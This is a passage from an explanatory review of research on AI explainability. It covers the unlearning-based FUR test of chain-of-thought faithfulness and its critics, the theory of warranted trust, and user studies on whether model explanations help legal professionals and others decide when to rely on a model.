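Next they take one step, such as the sentence about Eminem being a rapper, and train the model to make it less likely, using a method called negative preference optimization. A penalty keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones on four other reasoning steps from the same dataset. The training targets only nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers, because in earlier attempts the models often lost the ability to write out reasoning at all. It also changes only the part of each layer where previous research suggests that models store facts. For the next step in the chain, they start again from the original model.

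They then check that the unlearning worked and did little other damage. Efficacy is the percentage drop in the step's probability. They don't aim for 100%, since making an ordinary sentence impossible would probably harm the model's fluency. Specificity is the share of answers that stay the same on 20 other questions from the dataset. They also test general ability on MMLU, a broad exam. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, efficacy ranged from 21% to 48% across datasets, specificity ranged from 96% to 98%, and the MMLU score went from 63.9% to 63.8%.

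Finally, they ask the altered model the original question without a chain. Write M for the original model, y for its answer, Mᵢ for the model after it has unlearned step i, and yᵢ for that model's answer. The two measures are

ff-hard = 1 if yᵢ ≠ y for at least one step i, and 0 otherwise

ff-softᵢ = p(y | M) − p(y | Mᵢ)

The hard version counts a chain as faithful if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer. The soft version scores each step by how much the original answer's probability falls when the model unlearns that step. The score can be negative, because unlearning a step sometimes makes the original answer more likely.

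### What FUR found

Tutek and colleagues tested four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets. They compared FUR with Add-mistake, a test from Lanham and colleagues in which another language model puts an error into one step of the chain and the original model answers from the altered version. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each method changed the answer, with FUR first.

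| FUR / Add-mistake (%) | Llama 3, 8B | Llama 3.2, 3B | Mistral, 7B | Phi-3 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 39.6 / 16.2 | 64.4 / 31.1 | 40.0 / 31.6 | 39.1 / 27.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.3 / 18.0 | 68.6 / 45.9 | 60.0 / 35.7 | 46.2 / 38.5 |
| Sports | 29.3 / 30.0 | 64.9 / 65.5 | 45.3 / 36.8 | 54.0 / 52.2 |
| StrategyQA | 30.7 / 32.3 | 71.0 / 48.3 | 48.2 / 30.2 | 22.2 / 49.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 68.5 / 25.0 | 85.7 / 32.9 | 44.4 / 30.3 | 29.1 / 31.9 |

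FUR changed more answers in 15 of the 20 comparisons, so Tutek and colleagues think contextual tests may underestimate faithfulness. The model gives the same answer to the tested questions with and without a chain, which the simple score of Lanham and colleagues counts as unfaithful. FUR still found many cases where the written reasoning seemed to affect the model's answers. But nobody knows the true rate of faithfulness, so a method that changes more answers isn't necessarily a better test of it.

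The clearest exception is Phi-3 on StrategyQA, where FUR changed 22% of answers and Add-mistake changed 50%. Unlearning efficacy there was only 18.7%, compared with over 40% for the same model on ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, so FUR's low score may reflect weak unlearning more than Phi-3's chains of thought.

Efficacy and the rate of changed answers were closely correlated overall (0.889). Tutek and colleagues take this as a sign that the chains are generally faithful, because answers change more often when the steps are more thoroughly unlearned. It could also mean that harder training does more damage of every kind. In trial runs on 30 StrategyQA questions, raising the learning rate made the larger Llama model change 96.7% of its answers, but specificity fell to 59.5%. They chose much gentler settings for the main experiment, which kept average specificity at about 95% or higher.

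They also used GPT-4o mini to judge whether the chains written before and after unlearning supported different answers, in cases where unlearning had changed the model's answer both with and without a chain. By its judgment, the chains did so in 67% to 94% of these cases, depending on the model and dataset. So unlearning usually changed the model's written reasoning as well as its multiple-choice answer.

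### Do people pick out the same steps?

Tutek and colleagues tested whether the steps FUR identifies as important to a model are also the ones readers consider important. They showed 100 steps from the two Llama models to 15 volunteers, all graduate students familiar with language processing. The volunteers saw the question, the model's answer and the whole chain, and rated from 1 to 5 how well a highlighted step supported the answer. The correlation between their ratings and ff-soft was 0.15.

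Tutek and colleagues treat this as further evidence that faithfulness and plausibility don't go together, and suggest that models may need special training to produce reasoning with both properties. The result fits that view, but the study is small. Only one person rated each step, so we can't tell how much of the mismatch is disagreement between readers. With 100 steps, a correlation of 0.15 is not clearly different from zero. The sample also leaned heavily towards influential steps. Sixty of the 100 had lowered the probability of the original answer by more than half, and none came from the large group with little effect.

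### Answers that change for other reasons

Tutek and colleagues describe ff-hard as a lower bound on faithfulness. If the answer stays the same after a step is unlearned, the chain may be unfaithful, but the unlearning may also have failed, or the model may have had another valid way to reach that answer. If the answer changes, they consider the step faithful, provided the intervention was valid.

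Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, tested that condition. They repeated FUR on four of the datasets and also had each model unlearn an irrelevant sentence of similar length from elsewhere in the dataset. In one example, the question asks which object refracts light, and the model answers "eyeglasses". Unlearning the step that names eyeglasses changed the answer, but so did unlearning a sentence about how long something takes to decompose. In another control, they shuffled the words of the real step, keeping its vocabulary but destroying its meaning.

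| Answers changed, average (%) | Real step | Irrelevant sentence | Shuffled step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 67.6 | 45.6 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 36.3 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 22.8 | 20.9 | 20.4 |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, irrelevant sentences changed more than half as many answers as real steps did. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the two changed nearly the same number of answers, and on StrategyQA the irrelevant sentences changed more (29.7% versus 25.0%).

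Specificity was mostly above 95% in these controls too, so FUR's own checks would not have caught the problem. This is probably because ff-hard counts a chain as faithful if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer, and a typical chain has about eight steps. Suppose each round of unlearning leaves 97% of unrelated answers unchanged. If the rounds were independent, the chance that at least one of eight would change a given answer would be 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22%. Real rounds are not independent, since an answer the model is unsure of will tend to change repeatedly, but the calculation shows how a little damage in each round can produce a large score. It also fits Mitsuhashi and colleagues' finding that longer chains had higher scores, both with real steps and with irrelevant sentences.

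This weakens the claim that ff-hard is a lower bound. Without a control, some of the changed answers are side effects, so the true rate could be lower. The method still detects something in the smaller models, where real steps had a clearly larger effect than irrelevant ones. Subtracting the rate for irrelevant steps from the rate for real ones gives 14 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2 for the largest, though Mitsuhashi and colleagues are unsure that this isolates the effect of the step. They suggest that the difference is smaller in the largest model because large models have more alternative routes to an answer. They also reused the learning rates chosen for the 8-billion-parameter model, which may not have suited the largest one. These results show the need for the comparison with random parameter changes that Bentham and colleagues asked for in their original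 proposal.

### Current reasoning models

FUR has a more basic limit as a test of what users see. It excludes every question where the chain changes the model's answer, and those are the cases where the written reasoning most plausibly affected the answer. On the remaining questions, the model answers without a chain. FUR therefore tests whether the written steps match what the model uses when it answers directly, and the model may do something else when it reasons in writing. Tutek and colleagues accept the restriction because it keeps the text of the chain from influencing the result.

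This matters more for reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains before answering, and these can run to thousands of tokens. FUR took 16 to 20 hours per model and dataset to test about 230 questions, with chains averaging six to nine sentences. A chain of several hundred sentences would take much longer to test. Tutek and colleagues propose unlearning only the steps that seem most important, and found in a small trial that training a much smaller set of added parameters worked about as well. They also tested only questions that depend on facts, and expect the procedures behind arithmetic to be harder to unlearn.

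Evidence from other methods suggests that reasoning models differ in how much they rely on their chains of thought. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied analytical and commonsense problems, on which a chain of thought often helps little or even lowers accuracy. Models that had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model's output relied heavily on their chains. Ordinary instruction-trained models and other reasoning models often used the chain to support an answer they had already reached. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found that a chain can steer a model's answer without faithfully reflecting its reasoning. So neither a changed nor an unchanged answer is enough to establish whether a chain is faithful.

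Outside researchers can't run FUR on the leading commercial models because it requires access to the parameters. With several of these models, users also see only a summary of the reasoning, which makes it hard for outsiders to run even the simpler tests that edit the chain of thought.

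## Whether explanations help people trust and use AI well

Researchers who propose a way of explaining AI models often say it will increase users' trust. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg asked what that trust would consist of and when it would be desirable.

### What it means to trust a model

They start from trust between people. One person trusts another if they believe the other will act in their interest and accept being vulnerable to what the other does. The purpose of trust is to anticipate behavior when something could go wrong, so trust requires risk. A loan officer who uses a model's credit scores may lose money if a borrower defaults. Someone who asks a model a question they can already answer has nothing to lose, so asking whether they trust the model doesn't measure trust.

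People also trust a model to do something in particular, which the paper calls a contract, such as answering correctly, treating applicants of different races equally or keeping data private. A person trusts a model to keep a contract if they believe it can do so and accept being vulnerable to its actions.

Even trust in a model's correctness depends on more than its accuracy. Suppose a credit model makes yes-or-no decisions and is right only half the time. If an explanation shows that the model is usually right about one group of applicants and usually wrong about another, the loan officer can anticipate when it will be right and rely on it for the first group, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

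Trust is warranted if it is caused by the model's trustworthiness, meaning its ability to keep the contract. For example, suppose a paralegal has to check whether a non-disclosure agreement lets a company share information with subcontractors. A model answers yes and adds, "Section 4 allows disclosure to anyone who needs the information for the work." The paralegal finds its explanations convincing and stops checking its answers. The developer then swaps in a cheaper model that answers correctly 60% of the time instead of 90% but explains itself just as well. If the paralegal trusts the new model as much as the old one, the explanations were causing the trust, not the accuracy. The trust was unwarranted from the start, although it did less harm with the more accurate model.

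Jacovi, Miller and their co-authors propose a similar experimental procedure, in which researchers measure people's trust, make the model better or worse, and measure their trust again. The more people's trust changes, the more warranted their original trust was. Experimenters have to give people a fair chance to notice the change, because someone who relies on published test results has good grounds for trust but won't react to a hidden change until new results appear.

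Warranted trust can come from a model's reasoning or from its behavior. Trust is intrinsic when the user understands how the model reached its decision and this matches their idea of good reasoning for the task. The paper compares this to trusting a doctor who cites respectable studies. Extrinsic trust is based on the model's behavior, like trusting a doctor because of a record of correct diagnoses. This trust is only as good as the evaluation behind it, so the test cases have to resemble the ones the user will meet.

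A model's explanation of itself can support intrinsic trust only if it is faithful and the reader knows what good reasoning looks like. A layperson could follow every step of a small decision tree for a specialist task and still not know whether the steps were sensible.

On this account, increasing trust is a poor aim unless the model deserves it. Explanations can make a model more trustworthy, increase trust in a trustworthy model, or increase distrust in an untrustworthy one. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that people may be right to distrust even a well-designed system if there is good reason to believe that someone is using it against their interests.

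### Which tasks can test whether explanations help

Application-grounded evaluation tests whether an explanation helps people do a real task. The ratings of FEB's explanations and FUR's reasoning steps don't test this, since the raters had no decision to make. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024), Marasović, with Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, looked for datasets that would support such tests.

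They require a real application, with people who want the model's output and act on it, and inputs the model could realistically receive. The task should also take people notable effort or be something they do badly, because otherwise people have no reason to rely on a model. For studies of trust, they also require that something undesirable could happen, and they recommend prioritizing tasks with more than a low risk.

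CommonsenseQA, the source of the questions in CoS-E and ECQA, fails the first requirement because people can answer its questions, such as what a waiter does at the end of a meal, without a model's help. PubHealth, a health dataset, fails the second because the model checks each claim using a professional fact-checker's report on it, and no such report would exist yet for a new claim. Laptop reviews fail the third because they average 15 words, so a shopper can just read them.

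Of the 53 English text datasets they examined, 30 had a real application and realistic inputs, and 17 of those also required enough effort from people. Only six of the 17 involved more than a low risk, and two of these had badly garbled text. The remaining four cover medical trials, scientific claims, Indian court cases and non-disclosure agreements. The risk ratings are partly subjective and text length is a crude measure of effort, as the researchers acknowledge. But even if risk is ignored, only about a third of the datasets qualify, so most of the data that researchers had used to develop explanations could not show whether explanations help anyone.

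A final requirement is that the model be good enough to be worth consulting but not so good that it needs no human oversight. With the models of the time, this ruled out the medical trials task, where the system had to find the relevant articles itself and did poorly. Because models improve, researchers have to check this requirement again for each study.

### Checking claims against a contract

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues chose the non-disclosure agreements for their own experiment. Participants read an agreement and decided whether it supported a statement, contradicted it or didn't mention it. The researchers recruited them online. All had a degree in administration and law, worked in legal functions and had passed a reading test on similar contracts. Each condition had 35 to 40 participants, who each read up to six contracts, and the study collected 1,108 answers in all.

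The model was a 3-billion-parameter version of Flan-T5, further trained on this task. Participants had seven minutes per statement. The time limit was deliberate, because people who can do the task unaided can gain little from a model except speed. In a trial with five people working alone, all five judged a short contract correctly and four judged a long one correctly.

In the basic condition, participants could choose to see the model's answer and its confidence, but only after a delay meant to make them think first. A second condition added an "I don't know" option, a role as a legal assistant and a fictional record of past mistakes with their consequences. A third added feedback after each decision, such as a legal penalty for the client. The last two conditions kept all of this, but also showed participants an explanation after their first answer and then asked them to answer again.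 The explanation either highlighted the words that most influenced the model's answer or showed the three training examples that most influenced it.

The table compares people's performance with that of the model alone, using F1, a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

| Condition | F1 points below the model alone | Correct when the model was right (%) | Correct when the model was wrong (%) |
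|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | 17.0 | 76.0 | 28.1 |
| With role, record and "I don't know" | 18.5 | 77.3 | 14.3 |
| With feedback as well | 10.7 | 84.2 | 26.9 |
| With feedback and highlights | 9.6 | 87.0 | 14.8 |
| With feedback and training examples | 10.0 | 86.3 | 15.4 |

People with access to the model did worse than the model in every condition. Feedback made the largest difference, and adding either explanation to the feedback narrowed the gap by about one point at most. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues conclude that the model's predictions, with or without explanations, did not let people work faster without performing worse. To benefit, a person would have to study a contract just long enough to form an opinion and then use the model's answer to reach a decision quickly. The researchers doubt that adding more information to the answer will help people do this.

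The last column is weak evidence that explanations made people follow the model's wrong answers, because each percentage is probably based on fewer than 35 answers. Each condition had about 220 answers, and the model was right nearly nine times in ten. The drop from 26.9% to 14.8% would then be a difference of three or four answers. How people changed their answers after seeing highlights is more informative. In 11 cases they switched from a wrong answer to the model's right one. In 15 they abandoned a right answer that the model shared, and in three they switched from a right answer to the model's wrong one.

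The evidence on explanations is stronger than the evidence on AI assistance in general. The study had no group working under the same time limit without a model, so it can't show whether access to the model's answers helped. Participants also chose to see those answers for only a little over half of the contracts. The researchers later found no correlation between the model's confidence and its accuracy, so the confidence scores can't have helped much in spotting errors.

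### Letting the system decide what people see

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues propose a different division of labor, in which a second model predicts which of the first model's answers are wrong and defers those cases to experts. The first model handles the rest alone. Explanations could help the second model recognize errors and help the experts see where the first model went wrong.

Their own attempts at the second model failed. The best, a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the purpose, caught only 30% of the wrong answers. Adding highlights to the input lowered detection from 17.5% to 15% for GPT-4o and from 10% to 5% for a Llama 2 model.

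They then gave 43 participants contracts that the first model had misjudged. Each came with a warning that the model's answer was probably wrong and one of the two kinds of explanation. On average, participants said the explanations affected their decisions slightly to moderately. Highlights mostly helped them find the relevant passage, which suggests that the model often located the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Such help is useful in a contract of 1,600 words, though it is more modest than revealing how the model reasoned.

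The participants scored an F1 of only 34.2% on these cases, partly because some of the "correct" labels were doubtful. One researcher reviewed 29 examples and changed 11 labels, which raised the participants' score on that subset from 34.9% to 79.4%. The second figure is probably too high, since the researcher changed a label only after agreeing with the participant's reasoning.

The case for deferral rests on a calculation. The first model was wrong on 11.3% of the test set. If a perfect second model sent exactly those cases to experts, and the experts scored 34.2% on them, the combined performance would be

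0.887 × 100% + 0.113 × 34.2% ≈ 92.6%

The experts would need about 14 hours, compared with 123 hours to review everything. But most of that 92.6% comes from the first model, which would score 88.7% by the same arithmetic without any experts. With a second model that catches 30% of the errors and raises no false alarms, the total would be about 89.8%. So deferral would save a lot of time, but it can't improve the results much until the second model is far better at finding errors. The models in these experiments are several generations old, and newer ones may do better at both tasks.

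### Earlier studies of explanations in use

Other groups had more success with explanations. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues list eight earlier application-grounded studies with text, and explanations helped in four of them. Those four studies used parts of the input, similar training examples or extracted evidence as explanations. The four studies that included free-text explanations, one of them by Si and colleagues with ChatGPT, found no benefit.

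This pattern is discouraging for free-text rationales, but the studies differ in too many ways to prove that the format is the cause. Most of the successes involved much simpler systems, and only two of the eight studies checked whether explanations added anything beyond the model's confidence score. In two of the successes, people had picked out the evidence by hand, so it could hardly have been a faithful account of the model's reasoning. The evidence presumably helped because readers could use it to check the answer.

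Researchers have proposed several ways to keep explanations from making people trust wrong answers, including contrastive explanations, explanations that take less effort to read, and explanations that cite their sources.

### Teaching people when a model fails

A user who knows in advance what a model is bad at doesn't need to judge its explanations one by one. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) tried to teach users this by finding the kinds of questions a model often gets wrong and describing them in words. The teaching didn't make people more accurate when they answered MMLU exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025), which Marasović co-wrote, investigates why.

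One possibility was that the model's errors had no pattern worth teaching. To check, they grouped questions by subject or skill and calculated two numbers for each group:

coverage = wrong answers in the group / all the model's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

A group with 30 wrong and 60 right answers has an error ratio of 0.5, so the model fails on one question in three. If the model made 300 errors overall, the group's coverage is 10%. A pattern with low coverage is hardly worth remembering, and one with a low error ratio would steer people away from answers that are mostly right. Using an error ratio of 0.5 as the cutoff, Stringham and colleagues found useful patterns. On a set of school math problems, five skills accounted for 37.6% of GPT-3.5's errors, and one skill accounted for 11.2% of GPT-4o's.

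The automatic descriptions of these patterns were less successful. The method of Mozannar and colleagues never averaged above 3.25 on a five-point scale for how well a description matched a known pattern. The simpler method of giving GPT-4o the wrong answers and asking what they had in common often did better, with averages from 2.86 to 4.47 across models and datasets.

Stringham and colleagues also questioned the original measure of success, which was accuracy. A person may know that the model will probably fail on a question and still be unable to answer it themselves, so accuracy won't show what they learned. The researchers therefore asked 20 people, mostly language-processing doctoral students and their friends, whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions. The participants then studied the descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses that Mozannar and colleagues had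 used, and judged the 20 questions again.

Eighteen of the 20 participants got better at predicting when the model would fail, and the average improvement was large (Cohen's d = 0.88, p = 0.0009). People without graduate training in computer science improved by 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for those with it. Although accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, it fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because participants applied descriptions from the lessons to questions they didn't fit.

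The experiment had no group that judged the questions twice without the lesson, so some of the improvement may come from judging them a second time. The participants also never had to answer the questions, so the result shows that people can learn where a model is weak, but not that they make better decisions with it. In the trust paper's terms, this knowledge is a basis for extrinsic trust and distrust, and it doesn't depend on whether the model's own explanations are faithful. But it goes out of date, and someone has to find the patterns again for each new model.

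### Marasović's case for realistic simulations

Marasović's public statements increasingly emphasize how people use models. She wrote in the abstract of a University of Chicago talk, *Self-Explaining for Intuitive Interaction with AI*, from her years at the University of Washington, that free-text explanations "immediately tell users the gist of the reasoning". She also wrote that contrastive explanations help users understand how they could change a text to get a different label. The later experiments on faithfulness give reason to doubt that free-text explanations generally tell users the gist of a model's reasoning.

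By April 2023 Marasović was giving a talk that the University of Utah lists as "We propose [insert an explainability method] to increase human trust in AI", followed by the question of what this means and how to do it. That October she gave a keynote on the challenges of fostering "(dis)trust". She discussed intrinsic and extrinsic trust again in a 2025 podcast interview, according to Women in AI Research's *All Episodes*.

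In the University of Utah's *One-U RAI Announces Inaugural Awardees* (2024), she advocates testing through simulations in which "dynamic and complex interactions unfold over time", the risks are evident and people are accountable for their decisions, as they would be in real life. The contract study had already moved in this direction with its roles, records and feedback. The improvement with feedback supports her view that such conditions affect how people use a model. But the clients and penalties were fictional, and nobody worked on more than six contracts, too few to learn much about when the model fails. As a faculty fellow, she planned to build a testbed to assess whether language models, and her lab's methods for working with them, are ready to help students learn.
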